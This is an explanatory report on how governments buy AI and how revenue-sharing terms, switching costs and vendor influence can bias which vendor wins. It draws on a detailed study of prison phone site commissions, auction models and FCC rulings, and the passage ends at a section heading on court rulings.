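# Revenue-sharing and vendor lock-in as risks in public-sector AI procurement

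## How governments buy AI, and where a contract can bias the choice

Public procurement is how governments obtain goods and services from outside suppliers, and most of the AI in American government arrives this way. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities and found that five of the cities could not build AI themselves. Federal agencies have more engineers, but they also buy AI. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), contractors were involved in about 63% of the federal AI uses for which agencies reported an origin, and in 72% of those in full operation.

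In principle, an agency states what it needs, compares vendors' offers, and picks the best one. Several things can bias this choice. A vendor may pay the buying body. Leaving its current vendor may cost so much that the agency stays regardless of the alternatives. Vendors may also have helped decide what the agency asks for and how it judges the offers. The practical question is which contract terms can let a worse or more expensive AI vendor win or keep a contract, and what prevents this.

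Federal use of AI and spending on it are growing quickly. The official federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). GovExec puts the growth over 2024 at 105% and Brookings at 69%, apparently because they start from different totals for 2024 (1,757 and roughly 2,100). Some of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, which the agency attributes to having begun to report research uses, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The inventory also omits the Defense Department, where most of the money is. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* reports that the money committed to federal AI contracts rose from $675 million in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2026. The potential value of those contracts is $91.8 billion, and Brookings' *From governance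 to execution in federal AI policy* attributes about $90 billion to Defense.

### What an agency buys

The simplest purchase in 2026 is a chat assistant subscription, usually priced per employee. According to FedScoop, a White House budget office official said that more than three quarters of the large federal agencies reported giving a major chatbot to at least 10,000 staff in 2025.

An agency can instead connect its own software to a model through a programming interface and pay for each token, a fragment of text that vendors count to measure usage. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the fastest route and says it needs almost no hardware, but makes the agency heavily reliant on the provider for security and availability. A private copy of the model keeps the version stable and can keep the data in-house, but it is worth the cost only at high volume.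 The pricing method matters as much as the price. The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency, runs USAi, a platform that offers agencies several vendors' models. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (GAO, 2026), a review by the audit office of Congress, records that GSA sought usage pricing for USAi instead of licences because it expected most employees to use the platform little.

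Agencies also get AI through software they already have. The US International Trade Commission, a small agency, reported in its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) that it had found no covered uses of AI beyond those in commercial products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and Teams. Across government, GovExec counted 102 uses that run on some version of Copilot. An agency that acquires AI this way may never have compared it with alternatives. The rules on embedded AI have been uneven. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the White House memorandum on buying AI, exempts common commercial products with AI embedded in them. However, Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that a GSA contract clause effective from 19 October 2026 expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools.

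The most tailored option is a custom system. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hired a single vendor to develop software that looked for signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey responses. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements with four leading AI companies, worth up to $200 million each, outside the ordinary federal procurement rules. A government with enough skill can also adapt an open model itself.

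A single deal can combine these forms. Maryland's agreement with the AI company Anthropic covers an enterprise chat product and programming-interface tools, according to Government Technology, and engineers from a second company, Percepta, work alongside state staff.

### One purchase, from need to renewal

An imaginary state benefits office wants an AI assistant to help residents apply for food aid and to help caseworkers check who qualifies. Maryland announced a similar project in 2025, using Anthropic's Claude model; Axios' *Maryland taps AI for housing and government benefits* (2025) describes both uses. The mishaps in the example below come from real purchases.

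Procurement starts with a need. For example, an office whose phone lines jam every month wants fewer calls. At this point it could still hire people or simplify the form that callers ask about. Eyre's *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement* recommends that agencies ask before buying whether the job needs AI and whether existing staff could build the tool. Agencies are unlikely to ask this when the idea comes from the seller. GAO found that GSA had bought software for tracking building maintenance and received a chatbot with it. The vendor had offered the chatbot as an extra, and GSA had never stated a requirement for one.

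The office then does market research to find out what is on sale. Officials who know little about AI get much of their information from sales staff. In the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, sales representatives had considerable influence through their demonstrations, and vendors did not volunteer basic facts about their systems. One team bought a chatbot service without discussing the risk of false answers with the vendor.

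The office now writes its specification and publishes it in a request for proposals. Each requirement can reduce the number of vendors able to compete. For example, it is sensible to require that the assistant run inside the case-management software the office already owns, but this also favours the company that sold the software. Vendors then submit bids. VA leaders told GAO that a contract under the ordinary federal rules can take two years to award, and that at that pace agencies are no longer buying innovation.

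Buyers score bids to rank them. In one city, ten employees each gave every proposal between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to pick three vendors for a live demonstration. A scoring rule is the set of published weights a buyer uses to combine a bid's price, quality and other terms into one score. The choice of weights alone can decide who wins. Suppose vendor A earns 90 points out of 100 for quality and 60 for price, while vendor B earns 70 for quality and 100 for price. If quality counts for 60% and price for 40%, B wins by 82 to 78. If ten percentage points of weight move from price to quality, A wins by 81 to 79. Setting criteria well takes expertise that buyers often lack. Officials behind a VA system for assessing benefits claims told GAO that they had struggled to establish effective evaluation factors because they didn't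 have it.

The contract award sets the price, the term, who owns the data, who pays if somebody sues over bias, and how much support the vendor must provide. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor learned that its contract allowed it five support calls. Cities also had to sign before they could access systems behind a vendor's paywall, so some employees regretted their terms only after harm had appeared. A buyer with enough money and time can test products before making a large commitment. Maven, a military programme that analyses imagery for possible targets, did this by first giving small contracts to several vendors.

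When a contract's term ends, the office extends it, reopens the competition or stops using the system. Extending is the easiest option, especially when there is little record of how the system performed. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) found that a model for assessing storm and flood damage from aerial images had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, but they did not document the finding. FEMA kept the vendor for another twelve months, though it had retired the tool by February 2026. The Department of Veterans Affairs dropped its suicide-risk software in January 2023 because it judged that the improvement over existing tools did not justify the cost.

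Many purchases skip several of these steps. City employees can often use a government purchasing card to buy items below a certain price without a competition, and sometimes without anyone else knowing. Free and cheap AI tools almost always fall below that price. Cities also "piggyback", or adopt a contract that another government has already signed, often without renegotiating it. Federal agencies can order from catalogues of approved vendors whose prices GSA has negotiated in advance. These routes save months, but the buyer accepts the existing terms. FEMA used an existing contract to buy an AI tool for disaster planning because a new one would have missed its deadlines, and then could not require the vendor to test the system after the award.

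### Who chooses, who pays and who uses

In a public purchase, one party may choose a product, another pay for it and a third use it. Maryland's government chose its vendors, the Rockefeller Foundation helped to fund the partnership, and caseworkers and residents use the assistant. Governing's *Maryland Secures AI Grants to Improve SNAP, Medicaid, Unemployment Services* reports more than $2.6 million in philanthropic grants for AI tools in public benefits.

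Such a grant does not necessarily steer the choice, and it may pay for a service that residents would otherwise go without, but it changes each party's incentives. Officials spending someone else's money have less reason to hold out for a lower price. They also do not suffer when the assistant they chose misinforms an applicant about Medicaid, and the applicant cannot go to a competing benefits office. The Maryland Governor's Office announcement, *Maryland Governor Wes Moore Announces Landmark AI Partnership*, lists demonstrating how AI can improve government among the funding foundation's purposes. The foundation therefore has an interest in a visible success before the grant ends, while the state will presumably pay the running costs afterwards.

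The person who chooses a contract and the person who pays for it can also differ over time. A manager who signs a contract with a low first-year price may have left by the fourth year, when a successor has to pay a higher one.

The site commission is the best documented case of a buyer and a payer with opposed interests. It is a payment from a phone company to the prison or jail that gave it the contract. The prison or jail chose the company, but prisoners and their families paid for the calls.

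### Revenue share, lock-in and capture

A revenue share is any contract term that gives the buying body part of what the vendor earns from the contract. When the buying body pays from its own budget, this has the same effect as a discount. Suppose the benefits assistant costs the office $1 million a year. With a 10% discount, the office pays $900,000. With a 10% revenue share, it pays $1 million and gets $100,000 back, so the net cost is the same. But if another body pays the bill, or residents pay through fees, the discount saves the payer $100,000, while the revenue share gives the office $100,000 and saves the payer nothing. The office, which chooses the vendor, then gains from a higher price, because it would collect $150,000 if the assistant cost $1.5 million.

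Like a bribe, a revenue share can lead a government to favour a vendor for reasons unrelated to the product. Laws against bribery forbid payments to an official for private gain, which are usually made in secret. They do not cover a revenue share, which goes to the institution under a written contract term and may be entirely lawful and pay for something useful.

A switching cost is the total a buyer must spend or lose, once, to move from one vendor to another. It includes converting records, retraining caseworkers, rebuilding connections, and temporarily running two systems side by side. Vendor lock-in occurs when switching costs are high enough to keep a buyer with a vendor it would not choose if it were starting fresh. Let *d* be the yearly advantage of the best rival, counting both quality and price, *T* the number of years the buyer would enjoy it, and *S* the switching cost. The buyer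 gains by moving only if *d* × *T* exceeds *S*, so it is locked in when *d* × *T* is positive but smaller than *S*. For example, if the rival is better by $200,000 a year over three years and moving costs $900,000, the buyer loses $300,000 by leaving. With the same switching cost and period, the incumbent can charge up to $300,000 a year more than an equally good rival before the buyer gains by leaving.

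Economists have long studied how sellers use this power. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), which applies the theory to AI, cites the "invest then harvest" pattern, in which a seller gives up profit early to win customers, then recovers it once they are locked in. The paper adds that monitoring a vendor helps a buyer less when the buyer cannot easily act on what it finds, so lock-in weakens the pressure on the vendor to fix faults as well as to keep prices down.

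Renewal rates do not show whether an office is satisfied with its vendor or locked in, since it would renew in either case. A recent comparison with rivals can partly show whether the office would stay if leaving were free. GSA runs leading models through the same tests over time, partly to learn whether new versions justify their often much higher prices.

Procurement capture is a lasting tilt of a public buyer's specifications, choices or oversight towards a vendor's interest and away from the public's. It can happen without corruption or intent. For example, an office that has learned about AI from only one supplier may write that supplier's product into its requirements in good faith. Honest errors differ from capture in that they don't consistently favour one side, and a buyer that notices one tries to correct it. Maven's first contracts lacked the requirements that officials needed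 to hold vendors to account, which suited the vendors, but the officials noticed and wrote more exact requirements into later contracts. It would have been capture if the gap had survived repeated renewals because the people drafting the terms relied on the vendor's advice.

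## Commissions in prison phone contracts: how paying the buyer changes which bid wins

People held in American jails and prisons can usually make calls only through one phone company, which has an exclusive contract that typically lasts three years or more. Kukorowski, Wagner and Sakala (2013) found in *Please Deposit All of Your Money* that in all but a few places this company had to pay a site commission. They wrote for the Prison Policy Initiative, a nonprofit that campaigns for cheaper calls, but much of their evidence comes from the contracts.

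Public records of these contracts often include the losing bids, so researchers can see what a buyer turned down. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, banned site commissions in 2024, so most of the evidence describes the market before the ban.

*On kickbacks and commissions in the prison and jail phone market* (Wagner and Jones, 2019) traces commissions to companies that offered them to take contracts from rivals that paid nothing. Sheriffs came to depend on the income, and the companies had to keep outbidding each other.

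The phone company CenturyLink promised Escambia County, Florida, 96% of call revenue from its jail. Dethlefs (2014), in *Rates for Interstate Inmate Calling Service*, a letter to the FCC on CenturyLink's behalf, explained that the county had designed its invitation to bid so that the highest commission rate would win. To cover its costs, a company that gives up 96% of its call revenue must charge 25 cents for every cent that a minute costs it, unless it has other income. CenturyLink could offer this rate because it charged callers fees on top of the call price, offered no commission on interstate calls, and had already paid for its equipment after more than ten years at the jail.

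The fees also meant that the county's share of what callers spent was well below 96%. Sakala (2014), in *CenturyLink and Pay-Tel offer a peek down the rabbit hole*, reports an example from Vince Townsend, who founded a competing phone company. If a company takes $60 of every $100 as fees, an 80% commission on the other $40 is $32. A buyer that ranks bids by commission percentage can therefore pick a bid that pays it less.

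Gwinnett County, Georgia, chose between several offers from a single company, GTL, so differences between vendors cannot explain its choice. Under one offer, a 15-minute collect call cost $18.19 and the county received 64% of that, or $11.64. Under another, which was otherwise very similar, the call cost $4.25 and the county received 58%, or $2.47. The county took the more expensive offer after GTL raised the commission to 65%. Under the cheaper offer, it would have needed almost five times as many calls to earn the same amount.

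St. Louis County, Missouri, wrote a similar preference into its scoring rule. A bidder could earn up to 30 of 100 points for its commission, 20 for experience and viability, and 10 for a low cost to the public.

A bid can combine a high commission with low call prices. According to Prison Legal News' *Prison Phone Companies Fight for Lucrative Florida DOC Contract*, all three companies bidding for Florida's state prisons offered calls at under 10 cents a minute. GTL also offered a commission of 65%, rising to 70%, plus $100,000 a year for a "technology fund" and a free system for detecting mobile phones.

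### A worked auction

To isolate the effect of the award rule, suppose callers at one jail buy 200,000 × (1 − *p*/0.40) minutes a month when the price is *p* dollars a minute. They would use 200,000 minutes if calls were free and none at 40 cents a minute. Each minute costs the phone company 4 cents. A bid consists of a price and a commission, which here is a fixed monthly sum.

Suppose first that the highest commission wins. The most a company can offer is what it earns from calls after costs:

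(*p* − 0.04) × 200,000 × (1 − *p*/0.40)

Revenue minus the cost of the calls is zero at 4 cents a minute, where the price only covers the cost, and zero at 40 cents, where nobody calls. It peaks halfway between them, at 22 cents. At that price callers buy 90,000 minutes and pay $19,800. The calls cost $3,600 to provide, which leaves $16,200, and competition between equally efficient companies raises the commission to that full amount. A company that proposed a lower price would have less to offer the jail and would lose the contract.

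If the lowest price wins instead, companies undercut each other until the price reaches 4 cents a minute. The jail gets nothing, and callers buy 180,000 minutes for $7,200, which is twice the calling time for a little over a third of the money.

The commission brings the jail $16,200 but costs callers $24,300, or $1.50 for every dollar the jail receives. At 22 cents a minute instead of 4, callers pay an extra 18 cents on each of the 90,000 minutes they still buy, which accounts for the whole commission. They also give up another 90,000 minutes that they would have bought at 4 cents. Those minutes were worth an average of 13 cents each to them, 9 cents more than they would have paid, so they lose a further $8,100.

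Adding bidders does not lower the price of calls. The winner's profit is its earnings from calls minus the commission. Since the commission is the same whatever price the company charges, 22 cents is the most profitable price however large the commission is. A stronger competitor forces the company to promise a larger commission but gives it no reason to cut the price.

Suppose one company has costs of 4 cents a minute and its closest rival has costs of 8 cents. The lower-cost company only has to beat the rival's best possible bid. The rival could earn at most $12,800 a month before paying a commission, so a commission just above that amount wins.

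| Closest rival's cost per minute | Price if the highest commission wins | Commission | Price if the lowest price wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 22 cents | $0 | 22 cents |
| 8 cents | 22 cents | $12,800 | 8 cents |
| 6 cents | 22 cents | $14,450 | 6 cents |
| 4 cents | 22 cents | $16,200 | 4 cents |

Competition benefits the jail under the highest-commission rule and callers under the lowest-price rule.

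Most real commissions are percentages, which can push the price up further. A company that pays the jail 80% of its revenue keeps a fifth of the price but still bears the full cost of 4 cents a minute, so it sets its price as if each minute cost 20 cents. Its most profitable price in this example is 30 cents. Callers then buy only 50,000 minutes and the jail collects $12,000, so callers and the jail both do worse than with a fixed payment of $16,200.

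### Evidence from 37 state auctions

Marra, Miller and Sileo (2025), in *Phoning Home*, tested whether real auctions work this way. They asked all 50 states for their requests for proposals, the bids, the scores and the resulting contracts. They received some material from 43 states, and complete documents for 37 auctions, with 155 bids, for state prison systems between 2000 and 2019. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued the study as a working paper in 2024.

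The median price of a 15-minute local collect call was $1.65, and the mean was $1.62. Commissions averaged $11.34 per prisoner per month. When companies paid a commission, it averaged 67% of revenue, excluding fees.

Call prices varied with what the companies competed on. In the 18 auctions where price was the only financial term open to bidding, calls averaged $0.88. In ten others, the state had already set the price and companies competed on commission. Calls in that group averaged $1.91, and commissions averaged $23.10 per prisoner per month, the highest of any group. In the seven auctions that scored both price and commission, calls averaged $2.55.

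When the scoring rule gave the commission 25 percentage points more weight, bidders proposed prices $1.41 higher, in comparisons of bids by the same company that held the weight on price constant. They also offered about $5 more in commission per prisoner per month.

Buyers that wanted commissions also penalized high prices less. A bidder that raised its proposed price by $1 lost a quarter of the available price points in auctions that ignored commissions, but only 4% in auctions that scored them. The published weights therefore overstated how much a low price counted when commissions were also scored.

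These are correlations, and states that put a lot of weight on commissions may differ in other ways, such as having tighter budgets or caring less about callers. Marra and colleagues therefore built a model of the auction to estimate what would happen if a state changed only its scoring rule.

The model requires an estimate of how callers respond to price, so the economists used data from two states that had cut prices sharply. When New York reduced the price of a 15-minute call from $2.30 to $0.72 in 2010, calls rose from 8.8 to 15.9 per prisoner per month, and spending fell by 40%. New Jersey cut its price from $4.95 to $0.66 in steps during 2014 and 2015. Calls rose from 8.3 to 27 per prisoner per month, and spending fell by 56%. Averaging the two states, the economists estimated that a prisoner makes 24.47 − 4.41*P* calls a month when a 15-minute call costs *P* dollars.

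Each company knows its own costs and roughly how the buyer will rate its technical proposal. It bids a total score, and the highest score wins. The winner then chooses the most profitable mix of price and commission that still earns the score it bid. This means it sets the price that maximises the combined gain of company and buyer, then uses the commission to divide that gain. Callers' interests affect the outcome only through the points the buyer awards for a low price.

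If demand is *a* − *bP*, the winner's price is

*P* = ½ × (*a*/*b* + *c* − *W*/*b*)

Here *c* is the company's cost per call after subtracting its income from fees. *W* is the extra commission, in dollars per prisoner per month, that a bidder would need to offer to win back the points it loses by raising its price by $1. If the buyer gives no points for a low price, *W* is zero and the formula gives the price a monopolist would choose, which is the same halfway point that gave 22 cents in the worked auction. The more weight the buyer gives to price relative to commission, the larger *W* is and the lower the price.

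With equal weights on price and commission, the estimates imply that *W* is about 2.2. The average winner's fees slightly exceeded its costs, making *c* about −$0.08. The formula then gives a price of about $2.48, close to the full simulation's $2.49.

The number of bidders does not appear in the formula. When Marra and colleagues increased it from two to ten in an auction that scored commissions, the price fell by just 24 cents, and only because a larger group is more likely to include a low-cost company. With that effect removed, adding bidders raised the commission but did not change the price. In an auction without commissions, the same increase in bidders cut the price from $1.60 to about $0.38. In the 1990s, almost 30 companies competed for prison phone contracts while prices and commissions were both rising, which is consistent with the results for auctions that score commissions.

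They then simulated a ban on commissions, starting from an auction with four bidders in which technical quality counted for 67% of the score and price and commission for 16.5% each. That auction produced the $2.49 price and a commission of $25.04 per prisoner per month. Under the ban, the price fell however the buyer reassigned the commission's weight, and it fell most when all of the weight went to price. Even moving all of it to technical quality lowered the price, because a company could no longer raise its score by offering a commission funded by expensive calls.

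Banning commissions helps callers only if it lowers the price of calls. *The Price That Inmates Pay* (Marra, Miller and Sileo, 2022), an early draft, simulates removing the commission in a state that had fixed the price in advance. In the simulation, this only moved money from the state to the phone company.

In *The Commission Paradox*, the latest version of their paper, Marra, Miller and Sileo (2026) explain that a buyer that gets better at extracting the company's profit can raise prices and shrink the total gain from the contract. They again find that commissions raise prices, and that more competition lowers prices only once commissions are banned. The effect on company profits is less clear. They conclude in the 2026 version that commissions reduce profits, but in their 2025 estimates, profits averaged $12.32 per prisoner per month in auctions that scored commissions and $8.93 in auctions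 that did not. Within a given auction, however, profits fell as the commission's weight rose.

The FCC cited a draft of this research twelve times in its 2024 order, so the study's limits matter. The economists estimated companies' costs from only 16 auctions and the demand curve from two states. They studied no county jail contracts, such as those in Escambia and Gwinnett. The model predicted the scores of losing bids well. For auctions without commissions, its average price was roughly right ($0.96, against an actual $0.76), but it could not explain why prices were much lower in some of those auctions than in others.

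Fees are a more serious problem because the economists could not separate them from costs. The model treats fees as given, but the Escambia bid suggests that companies raise them to pay for commissions, so the model could understate the harm to callers. The problem also makes the effect of a broader reform hard to predict. With commissions banned and a 15-minute call capped at 90 cents, about 96% of simulated auctions would still attract at least three bidders. If a ban on fees also raised every company's net cost by 50 cents a call, only 52% would.

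The main simulations also hold the number of bidders fixed, so they cannot show whether companies would leave the market over several years. The direction of the price effect is better supported than its size, because the raw prices, the scoring weights and the model all indicate the same direction.

### The sheriffs' case for commissions

Sheriffs and prison officials defend commissions mainly by saying that the money pays for staff to administer the phone system and monitor calls. Staff of the Alabama Public Service Commission (2015), the state's utility regulator, accepted that jails bear these costs and should be able to recover them. They warned that jails might otherwise limit access to phones. Prisoners can lose access altogether, as *When Phone Calls Are Shut Off for Prisoners* (Quandt, 2026) reported from the Baxter County jail.

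Many officials also say commissions fund rehabilitation and care, according to Kukorowski and colleagues. Some argue that small jails need higher prices than large ones. Law360's *Ga. Sheriff Says Call Rate Cap Waiver Needed For Rural Jails* reports that a Georgia sheriff asked the FCC to let a large provider charge more than the federal cap.

Sheriffs have a stake in whether phone companies pay jails. The National Sheriffs' Association, which lobbied against regulating prison phone calls, had several of the largest prison phone companies as corporate sponsors in 2013. Still, supervising calls costs money, and a jail that does it has a good claim to some payment.

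Supervising a 15-minute call takes the same work whether the call costs $4 or $18, so that work is no reason for the payment to rise with revenue. The FCC's 2024 order allowed for costs of 2 cents a minute in prisons. Gwinnett County's commission came to 79 cents a minute on a 15-minute call, about 40 times as much. Jails may have higher costs than prisons, but a difference that large is very unlikely.

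A jail could recover its costs without a commission. In the worked auction, suppose supervision costs 2 cents a minute, every bidder must pay the jail exactly that, and the lowest price wins. The price is then 6 cents a minute. Callers buy 170,000 minutes for $10,200, and the jail receives $3,400, which covers its costs. Under the highest-commission rule, the jail receives $16,200 for 90,000 minutes that cost it $1,800 to supervise. Wagner and Jones suggest a similar cap of about 1 cent a minute. They would prefer that families paid nothing towards jail budgets, but a payment per minute at least gives a jail a reason to want more calls.

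A buyer recovering its costs also has no reason to count the payment when awarding the contract. If every bidder reimburses the same costs, the payment is no reason to choose one bid over another. A vendor whose system saves staff time deserves credit, but the buyer can give it in the technical score, which already includes security. Technical quality made up 66% of the average score in the state auctions.

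Cheap calls may themselves improve security. Abdul-Razzak, Arora and colleagues (2024) studied Iowa's nine state prisons as they introduced free video calls and made visits easier in 2021 and 2022. Misconduct fell by 27%, although that figure covers both changes together.

A better economic argument for scoring commissions is that a company with an exclusive contract will make large profits if nobody competes them away, and a commission at least sends some of that money to the public. This works if the state fixes a low price before companies compete on commission. Marra and colleagues also simulated this. At a fixed price of $1.00 per call, the prison system still received $16.33 per prisoner per month. Below about 18 cents, it had to pay the company, and free calls cost it $3.75 per prisoner per month, assuming the company kept its fee income. But a state that keeps the commission gains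 from setting the price high. In the ten real auctions of this kind, the average price was more than twice that in auctions where companies competed on price alone.

The payment can also sway the official who recommends the vendor. Gillespie (2004) reported in *Sheriff asks supervisors to renew phone contract* that a Mississippi sheriff asked his county to renew with its existing phone company, Evercom. The company had agreed to pay the county more and to give the sheriff's own department a $20,000 technology grant.

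Commissions can pay for programmes such as books, classes and treatment. These may well be worth funding, but their value does not depend on the price of a phone call. Kukorowski and colleagues argue that a commission spent this way is a tax on prisoners' families, and that a government that wants such a tax should pass it openly. Commissions are also an unstable source of funds. An official at the Crawford County jail told My Sullivan News, in *Commission Signs New Phone, Commissary Contract At Jail*, that a falling jail population was "a double-edged sword" because it reduced what the jail recovered from inmates.

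Counties that rely on commissions find them hard to give up. Dane County, Wisconsin, voted in 2007 to end commissions worth nearly $1 million a year, and one of its supervisors described the county as "addicted to this money". Two years later, the county negotiated a new contract that paid it an "administrative fee" of $476,000.

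## Banning commissions: the federal orders, the court rulings and the state laws

A government can try to stop site commissions from raising call prices in several ways. It can cap the price of calls, which leaves companies less money to pay commissions. It can also ban commissions, require prisons to favour the bid that costs callers least, or make calls free and pay for them itself. The FCC capped prices for about a decade before it banned commissions in 2024. Meanwhile, several states changed how their prisons buy phone service or made calls free.

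### Price caps without a ban

The FCC's first caps, from 2013, applied only to calls between states. Companies could charge at most 21 cents a minute for prepaid calls and 25 cents for collect calls, which the recipient pays for. Most calls from prisons and jails stay within one state, so companies could keep charging high prices and paying commissions on those calls. CenturyLink's bid in Escambia County, which offered no commission on interstate calls, fits this pattern.

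In 2015 the FCC lowered its caps and extended them to calls within a state. The new caps for prepaid calls were 11 cents a minute in prisons and 14 to 22 cents in jails. The FCC left commissions legal but did not count them as a cost when it calculated the caps, because it regarded them as a way for companies to share profits with prisons. Phone companies and several states sued.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided the case, Global Tel*Link v. FCC, in 2017. By then the FCC had new leaders, who no longer defended the caps on in-state calls. The court held that the FCC had no power to lower in-state prices. The FCC had relied on a law that told it to make sure payphone companies were "fairly compensated" for calls within and between states. The court read this as ensuring that companies earned enough, so the FCC could not use it to protect callers from high in-state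 prices.

The court also held that the FCC could not leave commissions out of its cost calculations altogether. If a prison demands a commission as a condition of the contract, a company cannot provide calls there without paying it. Suppose a call costs 8 cents a minute to provide, the cap is 11 cents, and the prison requires half of the revenue. The company keeps 5.5 cents a minute, which is 2.5 cents less than its cost. The court left the FCC to work out how much of a commission covered real costs of providing calls.

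The judges also rejected the FCC's use of industry-wide average costs, because companies with above-average costs could lose money on many of their calls.

After this ruling, a regulator that let prisons demand commissions also had to let companies recover at least part of them from callers. In 2021 the FCC capped interstate calls at 12 cents a minute in prisons and 14 cents in large jails, and let companies add up to 2 cents for a commission they had negotiated with the facility. This limited how much of a commission companies could pass on to callers, but prisons could still choose a company for the size of its commission.

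### The 2024 ban

Congress gave the FCC the powers it had lacked in the Martha Wright-Reed Act, which became law in January 2023. According to the FCC's *Incarcerated People's Communications Services; Implementation of the Martha Wright-Reed Act* (2025), Congress passed the Act largely in response to the 2017 ruling. The Act covers in-state calls and video calls, requires all charges to be just and reasonable, and lets the FCC use industry-wide average costs. It also requires the FCC to consider the cost of the safety and security measures needed to provide calls, but it does not mention commissions.

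The FCC used these powers in July 2024 to lower its caps and ban site commissions. It reasoned that commissions raise call prices, contribute nothing to the calls, and lead prisons to choose companies based on the commissions they pay. The research on state prison auctions supported this reasoning. The FCC also overrode state laws that required companies to pay commissions.

A company that cannot pay cash can offer something else, so the ban's effect depends on what counts as a payment. The FCC's definition of a site commission includes gifts, free goods and services, and technology allowances, whether the company gives them to the prison, the government that oversees it, or an agent of the prison. On its face, this definition covers the $20,000 technology grant that Evercom promised a Mississippi sheriff's department and the "technology fund" that GTL offered Florida.

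In the same order, the FCC banned separate fees, which companies had used to help pay for commissions, as in Escambia County. Without this ban, a company could have complied with the cap on call prices and still charged callers more through fees.

### Higher price caps in 2025

On 30 June 2025 an FCC bureau postponed the deadlines for the caps and other rules until April 2027. It found that the new system was causing practical difficulties and security risks well beyond what the FCC had expected. In October the FCC, which again had new leaders, replaced the 2024 caps with higher ones. It kept the ban on commissions and required full compliance by 6 April 2026, almost a year before the bureau's deadline.

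The 2025 caps come with a rate additive, a fixed amount of up to 2 cents per minute that covers the prison's or jail's own costs. The table's 2025 figures include this additive.

| Facility | Phone, 2024 | Phone, 2025 | Video, 2024 | Video, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisons | 6 cents | 11 cents | 16 cents | 25 cents |
| Jails holding 1,000 or more | 6 cents | 10 cents | 11 cents | 19 cents |
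| Jails holding 350–999 | 7 cents | 12 cents | 12 cents | 19 cents |
| Jails holding 100–349 | 9 cents | 13 cents | 14 cents | 21 cents |
| Jails holding 50–99 | 12 cents | 15 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |
| Jails holding under 50 | 12 cents | 19 cents | 25 cents | 44 cents |

The 2025 cap on the price of a 15-minute phone call from a prison is $1.65, up 83% from 90 cents. By coincidence, $1.65 is also the median price that Marra and colleagues found in state prison contracts from 2000 to 2019, so the cap would have left the call price unchanged in about half of those contracts. But callers in those years also paid fees on top of the price, and the FCC still bans those fees.

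Besides adding the 2 cents, the FCC made three changes to its calculations. One concerned free minutes, such as a weekly free call that a jail requires the company to provide. Suppose calls at a jail cost the company $10,000 a month and prisoners use 100,000 minutes, of which 20,000 are free. In 2024, the FCC divided the cost by all the minutes, which would give a price of 10 cents a minute. The company would then collect only $8,000 unless the jail paid for the free calls. In 2025, the FCC divided the cost by only the paid minutes, which would give 12.5 cents. The company would recover its costs, but paying callers would also cover the free minutes.

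The FCC also counted all seven categories of security costs that companies reported in 2025, after excluding five of them in 2024. Callers may therefore pay for more of the surveillance of their own calls, potentially including AI monitoring. Finally, the FCC created a separate tier for jails holding fewer than 50 people, where each minute generally costs more to provide.

Anna Gomez, the only commissioner to vote against the 2025 order, disputed the evidence for the increases. According to Prison Legal News' *FCC Releases Final Version Order Gutting 2024 Phone Cap Regulations*, she said that phone companies failed to submit relevant cost data they had, then complained that the FCC lacked data when a decision went against them. Her objection is reasonable, since companies have little reason to report low costs if they expect missing data to lead to a higher cap. The FCC acknowledged the limitations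 of its data and called the new caps interim for that reason.

### Is the additive a commission by another name?

Letting prisoners make calls costs jails money, so a rule against commissions has to distinguish reimbursing those costs from paying for the contract. The 2024 order let companies reimburse jails for their costs out of the capped call price. Critics warned that companies would compete on reimbursements as they had on commissions. A jail would estimate its own costs, and a company that wanted the contract would have little reason to question a generous estimate.

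The 2025 additive makes this harder by setting a per-minute limit. In its *Respondents' Supplemental Brief Regarding Mootness* (2026), the FCC said that the additive reimburses facilities' costs of providing calls and that site commissions remain illegal.

A per-minute payment, unlike a percentage commission, gives a jail no reason to prefer expensive calls. It also does little to help a vendor win a contract, because every bidder can offer the same 2 cents a minute.

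But callers still pay the additive, and the money goes to the body that chose the company. If a jail's real costs are half a cent a minute, the other 1.5 cents would be income. The demand estimates from the state auction study imply that a prisoner makes about 17 calls a month at $1.65 each. If every call lasts 15 minutes, the additive brings in $5.16 per prisoner per month, a little under half of the $11.34 average commission in that study. If the price fell to 72 cents a call, prisoners would make about 21 calls and the prison would receive $6.39 from the additive.

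Gomez's more serious objection is that commissions may not be limited to the additive. Prison Legal News reports that she reads footnote 278 of the order as leaving room for larger ones, even though the rules themselves seem to repeat the 2024 ban.

In the auction example from the previous section, each minute costs every company 4 cents, so under the 11-cent prison cap at most 7 cents a minute is at stake.

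| Rule | Price | Minutes | Callers pay | Prison receives | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on payments, highest payment wins | 11 cents | 145,000 | $15,950 | $10,150 | $0 |
| Payment of 2 cents a minute, price ignored | 11 cents | 145,000 | $15,950 | $2,900 | $7,250 |
| Payment of 2 cents a minute, lowest price wins | 6 cents | 170,000 | $10,200 | $3,400 | $0 |

If companies may pay the prison more than the additive, they compete on payments again and every company bids the full cap. The prison then receives three and a half times what the additive would provide. If the FCC enforces the limit but the prison ignores price when it chooses a company, callers still pay $15,950, and the limit only moves $7,250 from the prison to the company. Callers benefit when the prison must also choose the lowest price.

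The FCC's reading of its 2025 order is more convincing than Gomez's, since the agency kept the ban in its rules and told a court that the order had not changed it. That makes it awkward for the FCC to approve larger payments later. But the footnote that allows Gomez's reading is still a drafting mistake, because a company accused of paying too much could cite it. The FCC, which wrote the footnote, would then decide whether to act.

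### The First Circuit's ruling and the cases still pending

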